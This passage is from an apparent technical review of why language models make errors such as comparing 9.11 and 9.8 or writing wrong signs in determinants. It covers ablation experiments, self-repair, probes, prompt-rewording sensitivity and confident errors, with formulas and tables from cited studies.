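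Being readable as a date or a verse also doesn't seem to be enough to cause the error, because 8.12 and 3.25 in the table can be read that way and the model got them right. The September 11 attacks give 9.11 an unusually strong association, which might explain the difference, but 10.11 has no such association and the model got it wrong too.

Other details in the paper are also reasons for caution. Sandoval found that any eight of layer 10's sixteen even-numbered heads were enough for the repair and that no set of odd-numbered heads worked, although the network's design does not treat even and odd heads differently. Elsewhere the paper states that the repair needs all 32 heads, and the appendix labels the format that fails in the main text as successful.

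This repair would not establish interference even if it were reliable. The pasted output came from a run that already led to the right answer, so it may have added support for 9.8 as well as removing support for 9.11. The failing format could have been just a weak cue. Sandoval tried to weaken a suspected competitor by adjusting eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but this did not correct the error. That failure is weak evidence against the earlier result, because the neurons' activity hardly differed between the formats (1.80 against 1.68 in one case) and eight neurons are far fewer than Transluce's 500.

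### Do the models know which number is larger?

Removing a competing association can repair an error only if the model has separate support for the right answer. Researchers have looked for such support in a related task, comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55 per cent of these comparisons correctly, but a probe on its internal state picked the larger number 95 per cent of the time. Six other open models showed similar gaps.

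The probe read the state at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so the information was available there. However, the probe could have succeeded even if the state held only the two separate sizes, because the state encodes the logarithm of each number almost linearly and a linear probe can subtract one from the other. To check this, Yuchi and colleagues compared the two sizes that other probes had read out. When the numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other, this method did no better than chance, but the direct probe did much better in four of the seven models. Those four models had probably compared the numbers themselves.

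The models' prompts included a worked example and the probes' prompts did not, so the example may have caused some of the errors. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number regardless of its value, which Yuchi and colleagues attribute to superficial imitation of the example. Fine-tuning raised the seven models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent, but it could have taught them the task as well as giving them access to what they already knew.

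### Rare facts behind common words

Before Transluce's demonstration, researchers had improved a model's recall without knowing in advance which association they were removing. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, simplified the weight matrices in a model's MLP blocks. Any matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece of a matrix responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and adds one fixed vector, $u_i$, to the output with strength $\sigma_i$. Sharma and colleagues kept the strongest pieces and deleted the rest, a method they call layer-selective rank reduction.

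Sharma and colleagues mostly studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. They simplified a single matrix in one of its later layers by removing the matrix's weak components. This raised the model's accuracy on a set of Wikipedia facts from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent, with no further training. The largest gains came on facts that were rare in the training text. Before the change, GPT-J had usually answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the weak components, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue.

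The researchers used a fifth of the questions to choose which matrix to simplify and by how much, then measured accuracy on the rest, so the gain did not come from choosing a change that happened to suit the test questions. But they kept whatever raised accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the deleted pieces held a competing association. The effect was also much smaller in Llama-2-7B, which improved from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent on the same facts, and GPT-J gained nothing on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions.

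Later work showed that a common word can begin a phrase that contains the right answer. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave Pythia-1B the words "Madrid is located in". The full model continued with "the north of Spain", and the simplified one with "Spain". The full model named the right country but the wrong region, since Madrid is in the centre of Spain. A test that scores only the next token would give it no credit for the country, so some of the gain in GPT-J may reflect a change in phrasing.

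The probabilities for Madrid allow a check on what the deletion did. If it had lowered only "the" and "a", every other word would have gained in the same proportion. The last column shows the result of that calculation:

| Next word | Before | After | If only "the" and "a" had fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
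| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

Before the deletion, "Spain" was already more than three times as likely as "southern", and removing the two common words would have been enough to put it first. This fits interference well. But "Spain" rose more than removing those words alone can explain, so the deletion must also have strengthened it relative to the other words.

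Chen and colleagues also trained a small network and controlled both answers in its training data. After a certain token, half of the training examples continued with an answer that the network could find earlier in the sequence, and half continued with the same generic token. The trained network gave each about half of the probability. When the researchers removed its second MLP block, the probability of the answer from the sequence rose to about 0.98. The MLP block stored the generic association, while the other answer came through attention. Removing an association can repair an error only if the two are separated in this way.

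Their mathematics suggests why the two ended up apart. In a simplified network with $N$ ordinary tokens, where the generic token follows in a share $\alpha$ of cases, the first step of training gives the generic token a lead of about

$$\eta_{\text{MLP}}\,\alpha \ \text{ through the MLP block}, \qquad \eta_{\text{attn}}\,\frac{\alpha}{N} \ \text{ through attention}$$

where each $\eta$ is a learning rate. With equal learning rates and the 65 tokens of their experiment, the MLP block gets 65 times as strong a push. It learns the generic token almost at once, and attention then learns to find the other answer. The proof covers only the start of training, and large models have no guarantee of such a clean division.

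On school maths problems, the same kind of deletion helped when the prompt contained few worked examples. With one example, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent. With eight, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0 to 53.8. Increasing the number of examples from one to eight helped Phi-3 far more than the deletion did, so a weak cue in the prompt may have caused many of the errors that the deletion corrected.

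### Heads that copy false examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested a specific competing association by giving models up to 40 examples of a classification task with the labels swapped. For example, vegetables might all be labelled "sport", and the model then had to classify a beet. Over 14 datasets, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5 per cent after correct examples and 37.4 per cent after false ones. Its errors were intrusions rather than general confusion, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 false examples as it did at the start.

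Halawi and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier vegetables when the model processes "beet". They call these false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern. Switching off the five that best fitted this description, about 1 per cent of GPT-J's heads, reduced the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9 per cent.

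Switching off five random heads had little effect on average, so general damage doesn't explain the improvement. Overfitting is unlikely because the researchers found the heads with a toy task and tested them on the 14 other datasets. Accuracy after correct examples fell by only 1.3 percentage points, so that decline explains little of the reduction in the gap. As expected, the heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's, while the average difference for random sets of heads was close to zero.

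When GPT-J classified film reviews after examples with false labels, its intermediate layers favoured the right label more often than chance if the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not if they were "A" and "B". The ordinary meanings of "Positive" and "Negative" therefore supported the right answers, even though a model that follows swapped labels may seem to be correctly following its examples.

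More than half of the gap remained, perhaps because other parts of the network also copy the labels, or because setting a head's output to zero puts the network in an unusual state. The result may not hold for every model, since removing all the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy after false examples by 10 points but slightly lowered GPT-NeoX's. Guo and colleagues later applied the same approach to updated values by removing the heads in Pythia-160M that favoured the old ones.

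Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model can copy from its prompt without seeing a series of false examples. After "Japan is in Asia", Llama-3.1-8B became more likely to place Greece in Asia. Even a random word such as "Promotion" became a more likely answer if it had appeared in the prompt. Such words often became 10 to 100 times more probable, though usually from a very low level. Without the sentence about Japan, the model confidently answered that Greece is in Europe. It therefore had the right answer, and removing the source of the competing association restored it.

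Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each attention head to find which heads caused the copying. When they switched off 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the model's answers were close to those it gave without the extra sentence. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models, and found that the effect weakens as models grow. They also found a set of heads that mattered for at least half of the 16 kinds of fact they tested. Switching off these heads, 2 to 4 per cent of the total, reduced the copying without making the models perform worse.

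Liu and Chu trained the switches to put the model's usual answer back ahead of the copied sentence, which makes these repairs less surprising. They kept some questions out of the training, which guards against switches that only fit individual examples. Halawi and colleagues' result is stronger in one way, because they chose their heads by where the heads attended, not by whether the choice improved the answer.

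### Letter counts

In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's announcement, a reader described asking Llama "How many rs are in berry?" Llama answered zero. Transluce's tool showed active neurons linked to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader silenced those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is one question with no control, and the reader doesn't say how many other groups of neurons they tried. Asking about "the letter r" instead would be a simple way to check whether the abbreviation caused the error.

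An association with rupees can't explain the errors that Datta and colleagues found, because they tested many letters. They traced much of the problem to the models' last layers. The pattern was much the same in models with seven to nine billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not try switching off the last layers.

In tests with false examples, Halawi and colleagues tried to remove the competing association by skipping GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth, which raised its accuracy from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent. For letter counts, the expected effect of removal depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1", so it has an obvious competitor to remove. Llama-3.2-3B spreads its answers almost evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Its last MLP block still lowers the right count's probability by about 7.5 percentage points, but removing one competitor would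 probably do little because no single wrong answer dominates.

The test questions were split evenly among answers of 1, 2 and 3, so a model that always answers "1" gets a third of them right. If switching off the late layers merely changed Qwen's default to "2", it would get every question whose answer is 2 right and every question whose answer is 1 wrong, and its accuracy would stay at a third. A real repair would have to raise accuracy well above a third by correcting answers for words that contain the letter two or three times, while losing few correct answers for words that contain it once.

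## Errors that persist after removal

Switching off a suspected competing association often leaves the wrong answer in place. This would happen if the model never learned the right answer, but it might also happen if the model did. The association may have a second source elsewhere in the network, other parts of the network may compensate for the one switched off, or the wrong answer's lead may be too large for the removal to reverse. The removal may also weaken the right answer, as happened when Wang swapped internal states in prompts that redefined words.

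### Backups and counterweights

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 4 and a competitor gets 5 from each of two attention heads. Removing either head leaves the competitor at 5, still above the right answer, so each head looks unimportant when tested alone. Removing both corrects the error. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that interventions on neural networks systematically miss causes that duplicate each other in this way.

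The rest of the network can also change in response to a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the model's top answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

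Let $L$ be the competitor's lead over the right answer, $s$ the amount of that lead that the removed part supplied, and $\rho$ the share of the loss that the rest of the network restores. The lead after removal is

$$L' = L - (1-\rho)s$$

Suppose the wrong answer leads the right one by 1, and one part of the network contributes 2 to that lead. Removing that part puts the right answer ahead by 1 if the rest of the network doesn't compensate. If the rest of the network restores 70 per cent of the lost contribution, the wrong answer still leads by 0.4 and the error persists.

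Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes more than replaced the head's lost contribution. Some of it came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the final matrix is applied. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so normalisation magnifies what remains. This can't keep a wrong answer in front by itself, because it scales every logit by nearly the same factor. Neurons that had been cancelling the head's output also contributed to the compensation. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

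The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads do much of the copying of that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the correct name's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their contribution. Holding those eight at their original outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57.

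Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part until the main parts are removed. They therefore remove the main parts first, then look for heads whose removal now has a larger effect than before. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

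Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that these parts react to a loss at all. They had four models judge statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal in one or two key neurons instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 changed steadily with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing at first and then jump. Of those 68, 52 worked against the signal. On this view, most self-repair happens because later components that were already counteracting the removed part stop doing so. However, the evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose components whose output was visibly related to truth or falsity.

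Ahmad and colleagues also point out that deleting part of a model may not neutralise it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The neutral value is 2, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model towards "false" whatever the statement. Deleting the source of a competing association in this way could therefore strengthen that association.

All four experiments on compensation measured support for correct answers. Networks may well compensate for the loss of a competitor in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

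### Sign errors in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested removal on a large set of real mistakes. They used five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and two kinds of problem. The determinant of a 4×4 matrix requires a sum of terms with alternating signs. Integration by parts uses the formula

$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

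and each repeated use puts a new minus sign inside the previous step. In one determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term where a plus belonged. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, but it got 323 instead of 83.

The researchers collected 1,528 solutions with a wrong sign followed by a correct number, and 1,725 correct solutions. About two thirds of the wrong signs were minuses. The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and measured how far the written sign led the other one at each layer. When a wrong sign had a clear lead, that lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task.

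Some of these late layers, which Agarwal and colleagues call stamps, push towards a minus whichever sign the model goes on to write. Others are amplifiers, which strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. Layers 75 and 78 of Qwen are stamps. When Qwen correctly writes a plus, they still push towards a minus, and layer 77 pushes against them. Layer 78 was already a stamp before Qwen was trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.3-70B has an amplifier in layer 79. None of the stamps favoured a plus, perhaps because written mathematics marks negative numbers and usually leaves positive ones unmarked, though the researchers have not checked this against training text.

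A stamp fits the definition of a competing association quite well, because its support for a minus does not depend on the problem. An amplifier, which increases a lead the wrong sign already has, does not fit the definition. If it raises that lead from 2 to 6, removing it brings the lead back to 2 and the sign is still wrong.

The researchers then removed the layers' contributions to the sign. Outside Llama, no single layer lowered the wrong sign's average lead by more than 0.63 on new problems. Removing the contributions of five layers together did more. These are the results for new determinant errors, with the average for random sets of five layers in the last column:

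| | Errors tested | Change in the wrong sign's lead | Signs reversed | Signs reversed by random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 192 | −4.25 | 41 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 147 | −2.52 | 24 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 126 | −1.24 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 142 | −0.32 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 150 | −0.19 | 2 | 3.4 |

In four of the models, the chosen layers clearly mattered more than random ones, but at least 78 per cent of the errors persisted in every model. On integration by parts, removal roughly halved Llama's average lead, from 14.6 to 7.5, but reversed only one of 21 signs. Removal also introduced errors: in Mistral it reversed 16 of 122 correct signs, a higher rate than for the errors.

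### A habit of writing minus

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a stronger intervention. They took the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of a minus and lowers the score of a plus, and scaled it to unit length. Calling this direction $\hat{d}$, they changed the output $h$ of two late layers to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the layer's push along the direction. With $\alpha = 3$, it turns the push around and doubles it.

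At $\alpha = 3$, the subtraction reversed between 4 per cent and 93 per cent (13 of 14 integration problems in Llama) of the minus signs in new error cases, depending on the model and task. A random direction of the same size reversed one sign in 923, so general disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

The reversals are weak evidence that the models had support for the right sign. The test compared only two signs, so a strong enough push away from minus always produces a plus, even in a model with no information about which is correct. Most of the effect also came from subtracting more than removal requires. Among 163 new determinant errors in which the sign Llama wrote scored higher than the other sign, the subtraction reversed 14 at $\alpha = 1$ and 71 at $\alpha = 3$.

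Correct solutions provide a better test. If a habit of writing minus is all that stands between a model and the right sign, removing the habit should fix wrong minuses and leave correct ones alone, since the rest of the network would still support those. These are the percentages of minuses that the subtraction reversed at $\alpha = 3$:

| | Wrong, determinants | Correct, determinants | Wrong, integrals | Correct, integrals |
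|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 | 95 | 81 | 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34 | 63 | 76 | 75 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39 | 59 | 54 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 | 42 | 37 | 0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In Llama, the subtraction made 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants wrong, but none of 72 correct plus signs. It reduced the model's tendency to write minus, whether or not minus was correct. On determinants, correct minus signs were more easily changed than wrong ones in every model except Phi-4, whereas a clean repair would mainly change the wrong ones.

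In Qwen, the subtraction came closest to a clean repair on integration by parts, where it fixed 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 correct ones. The correct signs may have stayed unchanged only because they had larger leads, so the comparison would need to match the two groups on their leads.

The researchers also tried to repair errors by copying in the average state from correct solutions. At layer 79 of Llama, this seemed to fix 27 of 189 determinant errors. When the correct solutions had the same written sign as the errors, it fixed only 8. Most of the apparent repairs had come from the mix of pluses and minuses in the correct solutions.

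### Why Phi-4 resisted

In Phi-4, the wrong sign's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, or odds of about 54 million to one. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the medians were mostly between 5.5 and 7.5. The subtraction at $\alpha = 3$ cut Phi-4's lead roughly in half, which still left the wrong sign ahead. In the first batch of problems, which covered both tasks, the standard doses changed only two signs, and these had the smallest leads in the batch, 3.5 and 3.75.

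Support for the wrong sign in Phi-4 also came from about 15 layers. Removing all 15 lowered the average lead by only 1.34. A much larger intervention ($\alpha = 12$) in one layer did reverse 12 of 57 signs, so the direction affects Phi-4's output, but an intervention that large could override a correct answer just as easily.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works better against stamps than against amplifiers. Llama doesn't fit this pattern, because it relies on an amplifier and subtraction still reversed 81 per cent of its wrong minus signs on integration by parts. The size of the wrong sign's lead and the number of layers contributing to it seem to explain more. Neither shows whether Phi-4 had any support for the right sign. Phi-4 solved only 11 per cent of the determinants, so it may not have known the right sign at all.

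### Circuits that leave out the errors

Researchers may also look for the competitor in the wrong place. They often explain a model's behaviour on a task by identifying a circuit, a small set of parts that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 884 of 100,000 cases. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all parts outside the circuit with average values, four kinds of circuit matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its wrong ones.

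Each sentence had two possible names, so a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right name. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore corrected 58 to 89 per cent of the errors. This suggests interference from the ablated parts, but a circuit can also favour the right name more strongly than the full model does, and it would then correct errors whatever their cause.

Zhang and colleagues later found some of the missing causes. They restored attention heads at selected positions in one circuit, and the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. The circuit's agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same size reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors.

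The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137. Who receives a gift doesn't depend on whether it is a bone or a snack, so these errors are good candidates for interference from an irrelevant word. However, the researchers made this change in the circuit, and they don't know which feature of the objects matters.

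A researcher who ablates only the parts known to produce right answers could therefore miss the source of an error. This risk doesn't apply to every task. On one set of science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B circuit matched 80.0 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. But among right answers with leads as small as those of the errors, it matched only 46.7 per cent. The circuit was therefore poor at matching the model's close decisions, whether they were right or wrong.

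### Predicting which errors removal will fix

The formula for the lead gives a prediction that researchers can check. Removal reverses an error when $(1-\rho)s$ is greater than $L$. The cost depends on how much support the same parts give to correct answers. If they supply $s_c$ of a correct answer's lead $M$, and the network compensates to the same degree, that answer survives when $(1-\rho)s_c$ is less than $M$. This gives three grades of error:

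| Expected result | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair | $(1-\rho)s > L$ | $(1-\rho)s_c < M$ | GPT-J's copying of false labels |
| Repair at a cost | $(1-\rho)s > L$ | $(1-\rho)s_c > M$ | Gemma's wrong minuses in determinants |
| No repair | $(1-\rho)s < L$ | Either | Phi-4's wrong signs |

Errors should be easiest to remove cleanly when the competing association has a small lead and comes from a few parts of the model that correct answers don't need. Halawi and colleagues came close to clean removal when they ablated five attention heads in GPT-J, which reduced accuracy only slightly after correct examples. Removing a general habit should also remove some correct answers, because the habit is often right. When the competing association has a large lead or many separate sources, the error should persist after any removal small enough to leave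 the rest of the model working.

Researchers could estimate these quantities on one set of problems and predict the outcome on another. Within a model, the errors with the smallest leads should disappear first. This happened in Phi-4, and in Mistral the five-layer removal mainly reversed determinant errors with leads of about 2 to 3. Both patterns are only suggestive, because Agarwal and colleagues noticed them after the fact. The prediction would be wrong if the size of the lead, relative to what the removed parts supply, were unrelated to which errors disappear.

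Researchers could attribute any failed ablation to a hidden competitor unless they test that explanation. If a second source is responsible, they should be able to find it and correct the error by removing both sources. If self-repair causes the error to persist, holding the backup components at their original outputs during the ablation should eliminate it. If these tests also fail, the explanation is unsupported.

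The clearest evidence that a competing answer did not cause an error would come from an ablation that makes it no more probable than ordinary wrong answers. If the right answer is then still no more probable than the other wrong ones, and the same ablation leaves right answers intact on matched controls, the model must lack the answer or need a better cue. A choice between plus and minus has no other wrong answers to compare, so the minuses the model gets right have to serve as the control. When no intervention can lower the competitor that far without also damaging correct answers, as in Phi-4 so far, ablation can't be used to determine whether the error comes from interference or missing knowledge.

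## Which errors change with small changes to the prompt

Rewording a question is a much easier test than ablation because it needs no access to the model's internals. An error is brittle if it appears or disappears when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, the label before the reply determined whether Llama compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly. Other errors persist through every rewording. If competition between answers causes an error, its brittleness should depend on how far the wrong answer is ahead of the right one.

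### Close contests and lopsided ones

Suppose the wrong answer leads the right one by a margin $m$, and each rewording shifts that margin by a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation $s$. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the chance that a rewording puts the right answer ahead is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 2$, an error with a margin of 1 flips 31 per cent of the time, one with a margin of 3 flips 7 per cent of the time, and one with a margin of 6 about 0.1 per cent. Phi-4's wrong signs, with a median lead of 17.8, would practically never flip. Close contests are therefore brittle. Lopsided ones are stable, and they also look confident, since a margin of 6 means odds of about 400 to one.

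The same formula applies to right answers, so rewording breaks some answers and repairs others. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that when two 7-billion-parameter models answered paraphrased science questions, some right answers became wrong and some wrong answers became right. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Random shifts can cause such a loss when a model starts with more right answers than wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a tenth of each group flips, the model loses eight right answers and gains two.

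Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured how the flip rate depends on the margin. GPT-4.1 judged which of two responses to each of 500 prompts was better, on a scale where 0 is a tie and 2 a strong preference. Yorke then reran the same judgments unchanged, and took the margins from a separate run. The last column shows the formula's predictions with $s = 1.1$, a value chosen here to fit the results:

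| Margin | Verdicts that changed (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 33.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 17.6 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 |

The fit is fairly good for such a simple formula, although the verdicts are opinions about quality, not answers to factual questions. The verdicts changed between runs of the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should prevent this. A likely reason, reported in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), is that small numerical differences between computer chips can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Researchers who reword a prompt therefore need to know how often the answer changes without any rewording. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9 per cent of verdicts changed, but 21.2 per cent had changed on a rerun of the original instructions.

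The value of $s$ probably varies a lot with the question and the rewording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often models give in to pressure from a user. On the log-odds scale, it found a spread of 0.45 between paraphrases and 2.26 between questions. The 0.45 covers only the effect a paraphrase has on all questions alike, so the shift on a single question could be larger. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on physics problems and found that restating quantities in equivalent units lowered the right answer's log-probability by at least 0.5 in all five groups of problems with results.

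Asking the same question repeatedly is no substitute for rewording it. At temperature $T$, a model divides its logits by $T$ before applying softmax, so with two candidates the trailing answer appears with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m/T}}$$

With a margin of 2 and a temperature of 0.5, sampling would produce the competing answer 2 per cent of the time, while rewording with $s = 2$ would flip the same answer 16 per cent of the time. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gives an example from biology, where models selected genes from a fixed set of data. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even though each prompt gave nearly the same selection on every run. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may be justified.

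### Alternation and scatter

Guesses can also change with small changes to the prompt, so this sensitivity alone is not evidence of interference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when uncertain because training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model that has never learned which band played at the Boardwalk club may name a different band each time the question is reworded.

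The answers themselves help to separate the two causes. Interference should make a model alternate between the right answer and one competitor, while guesses should scatter over many candidates. In the earlier toy case, the right answer has a logit of 4 under interference and 1 under ignorance, and the eighteen bystanders have 1 each. When the model gives something other than the competitor, the chance that it is the right answer is

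$$\frac{e^{z_{\text{right}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{right}}/T} + 18\,e^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this is 53 per cent under interference and 5 per cent under ignorance. At 0.5, it rises to 96 per cent under interference but stays at 5 per cent under ignorance. The calculation does not depend on the competitor's score, so the comparison works even when the competitor is far ahead, provided the researchers collect enough answers.

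The comparison fails on questions with only two possible answers, such as whether to walk or drive, because any change of answer looks like alternation. Even with more possible answers, a model with partial knowledge may have narrowed the candidates to two and be guessing between them. Alternation is good evidence that the right answer has some support, but it doesn't show that the competitor's support comes from an irrelevant association.

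Existing studies mostly record whether answers are correct or whether they agree across prompts, but not both. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* asked each question in 30 paraphrases and separated errors that some rewording or change of settings corrected from those that none did. Among the correctable errors, a Gemma model answered the typical question correctly in 17 per cent of paraphrases, and a Llama model did so in 13 per cent. Under the margin formula, these rates mean that the wrong answer was ahead by about one standard deviation. The paper recommends using ten paraphrases, which give mostly the same labels as all 30. But a question that a model answers correctly 13 per cent of the time has a 25 per cent chance of being answered wrongly in all ten paraphrases, if they are independent, so some errors that seem impossible to correct by rewording are only fairly stable.

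Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected 16 answers to each question and separated errors where all 16 had the same meaning from errors where the answers varied. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many uniform ones, or slightly more. At their temperature of 0.5, a wrong answer that leads a single rival by 1 logit would appear in all 15 sampled answers only 15 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 2 would do so 76 per cent of the time. The uniform errors are therefore mostly ones where the wrong answer has a large lead. The errors that larger models avoid seem to be mainly those where the lead is small or the model's guesses are scattered.

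Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes the uniform errors, but they mention common misconceptions in the training text as one possibility. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a uniform error. This low overlap counts against widely shared misconceptions as the main cause, though it may also be low because the larger Llama model answers more of the questions correctly.

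### Confident errors on known facts

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. To rule this out, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model had answered correctly all six times it was asked. They then asked these questions again in the voice of a child with a school project, or after a story about a weak student named Bob. They also discarded 10 to 45 per cent of the apparent errors, including answers that contained a synonym of the right one.

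Mistral-7B assigned the wrong answer a probability of at least 0.5 in about a fifth of the remaining errors. The instruction-tuned version assigned it at least 0.9 in about a fifth, which means the wrong answer's logit was at least 2.2 higher than any other answer's. Methods that use low confidence to detect errors missed many of these.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more ordinary requests for help, which human readers rated as neutral. These prompts caused errors on 4 to 11 per cent of the known questions. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence.

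Models tended to get the same questions wrong under different prompts. In the wider set of prompts in *HACK*, any two types of prompt shared 29 to 47 per cent of the errors that either caused. If each prompt had made a random 10 per cent of known answers fail, the overlap would be only about 5 per cent. Either some known answers have much smaller leads over competing answers than others do, or the errors have a cause that several prompts share.

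Confident errors were especially likely to recur across prompts. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by the answer's probability, pairs of prompts shared 26 to 41 per cent of their confident errors, compared with 5 to 14 per cent for equally large random samples of errors. Simhi and colleagues conclude that confident errors are a distinct group and not noise. They are clearly not noise, but the margin formula predicts the same recurrence without a distinct group, because a wrong answer with a large lead is the least likely to change when the prompt does.

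The formula is also consistent with such errors on known facts, as long as they are rare. If the right answer leads by 2 under one prompt, the margin has to move by 4.2 for the wrong answer to lead by 2.2. With $s = 2$, that happens about 2 per cent of the time.

The shifts may not have been random, though, since the later prompts contained fewer examples and may have been weaker cues. Some of the answers look like intrusions. Asked for the technical term for a solid with five flat faces, Gemma-2-9B first answered "pentahedron" and then, when told to be fully correct and factual, "pentagon". The model may have switched to the more familiar word because that word is also associated with "five" and "flat", but confirming this would require a matched control.

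### The car wash question under different prompts

The most detailed prompt experiments on a single error concern the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Jo tried six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. One element was a template called STAR, which tells the model to write the situation, the task, the action and the result. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and put the same template inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial tool for job interview coaching.

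| Model | Prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role and template | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 |
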